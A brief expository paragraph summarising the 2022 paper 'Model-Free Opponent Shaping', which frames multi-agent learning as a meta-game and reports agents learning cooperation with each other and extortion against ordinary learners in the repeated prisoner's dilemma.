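In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Chris Lu and colleagues treated the whole learning process as a larger game. Each stage of this game is a complete run of the original one, and its state includes what the agents have learned so far. An action that teaches a rival something therefore changes the state, and ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate its future effects. When two agents using this method played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned to cooperate. Against an ordinary learner, an agent using the method learned extortion, training its opponent to accept the smaller share of the gains from cooperation.
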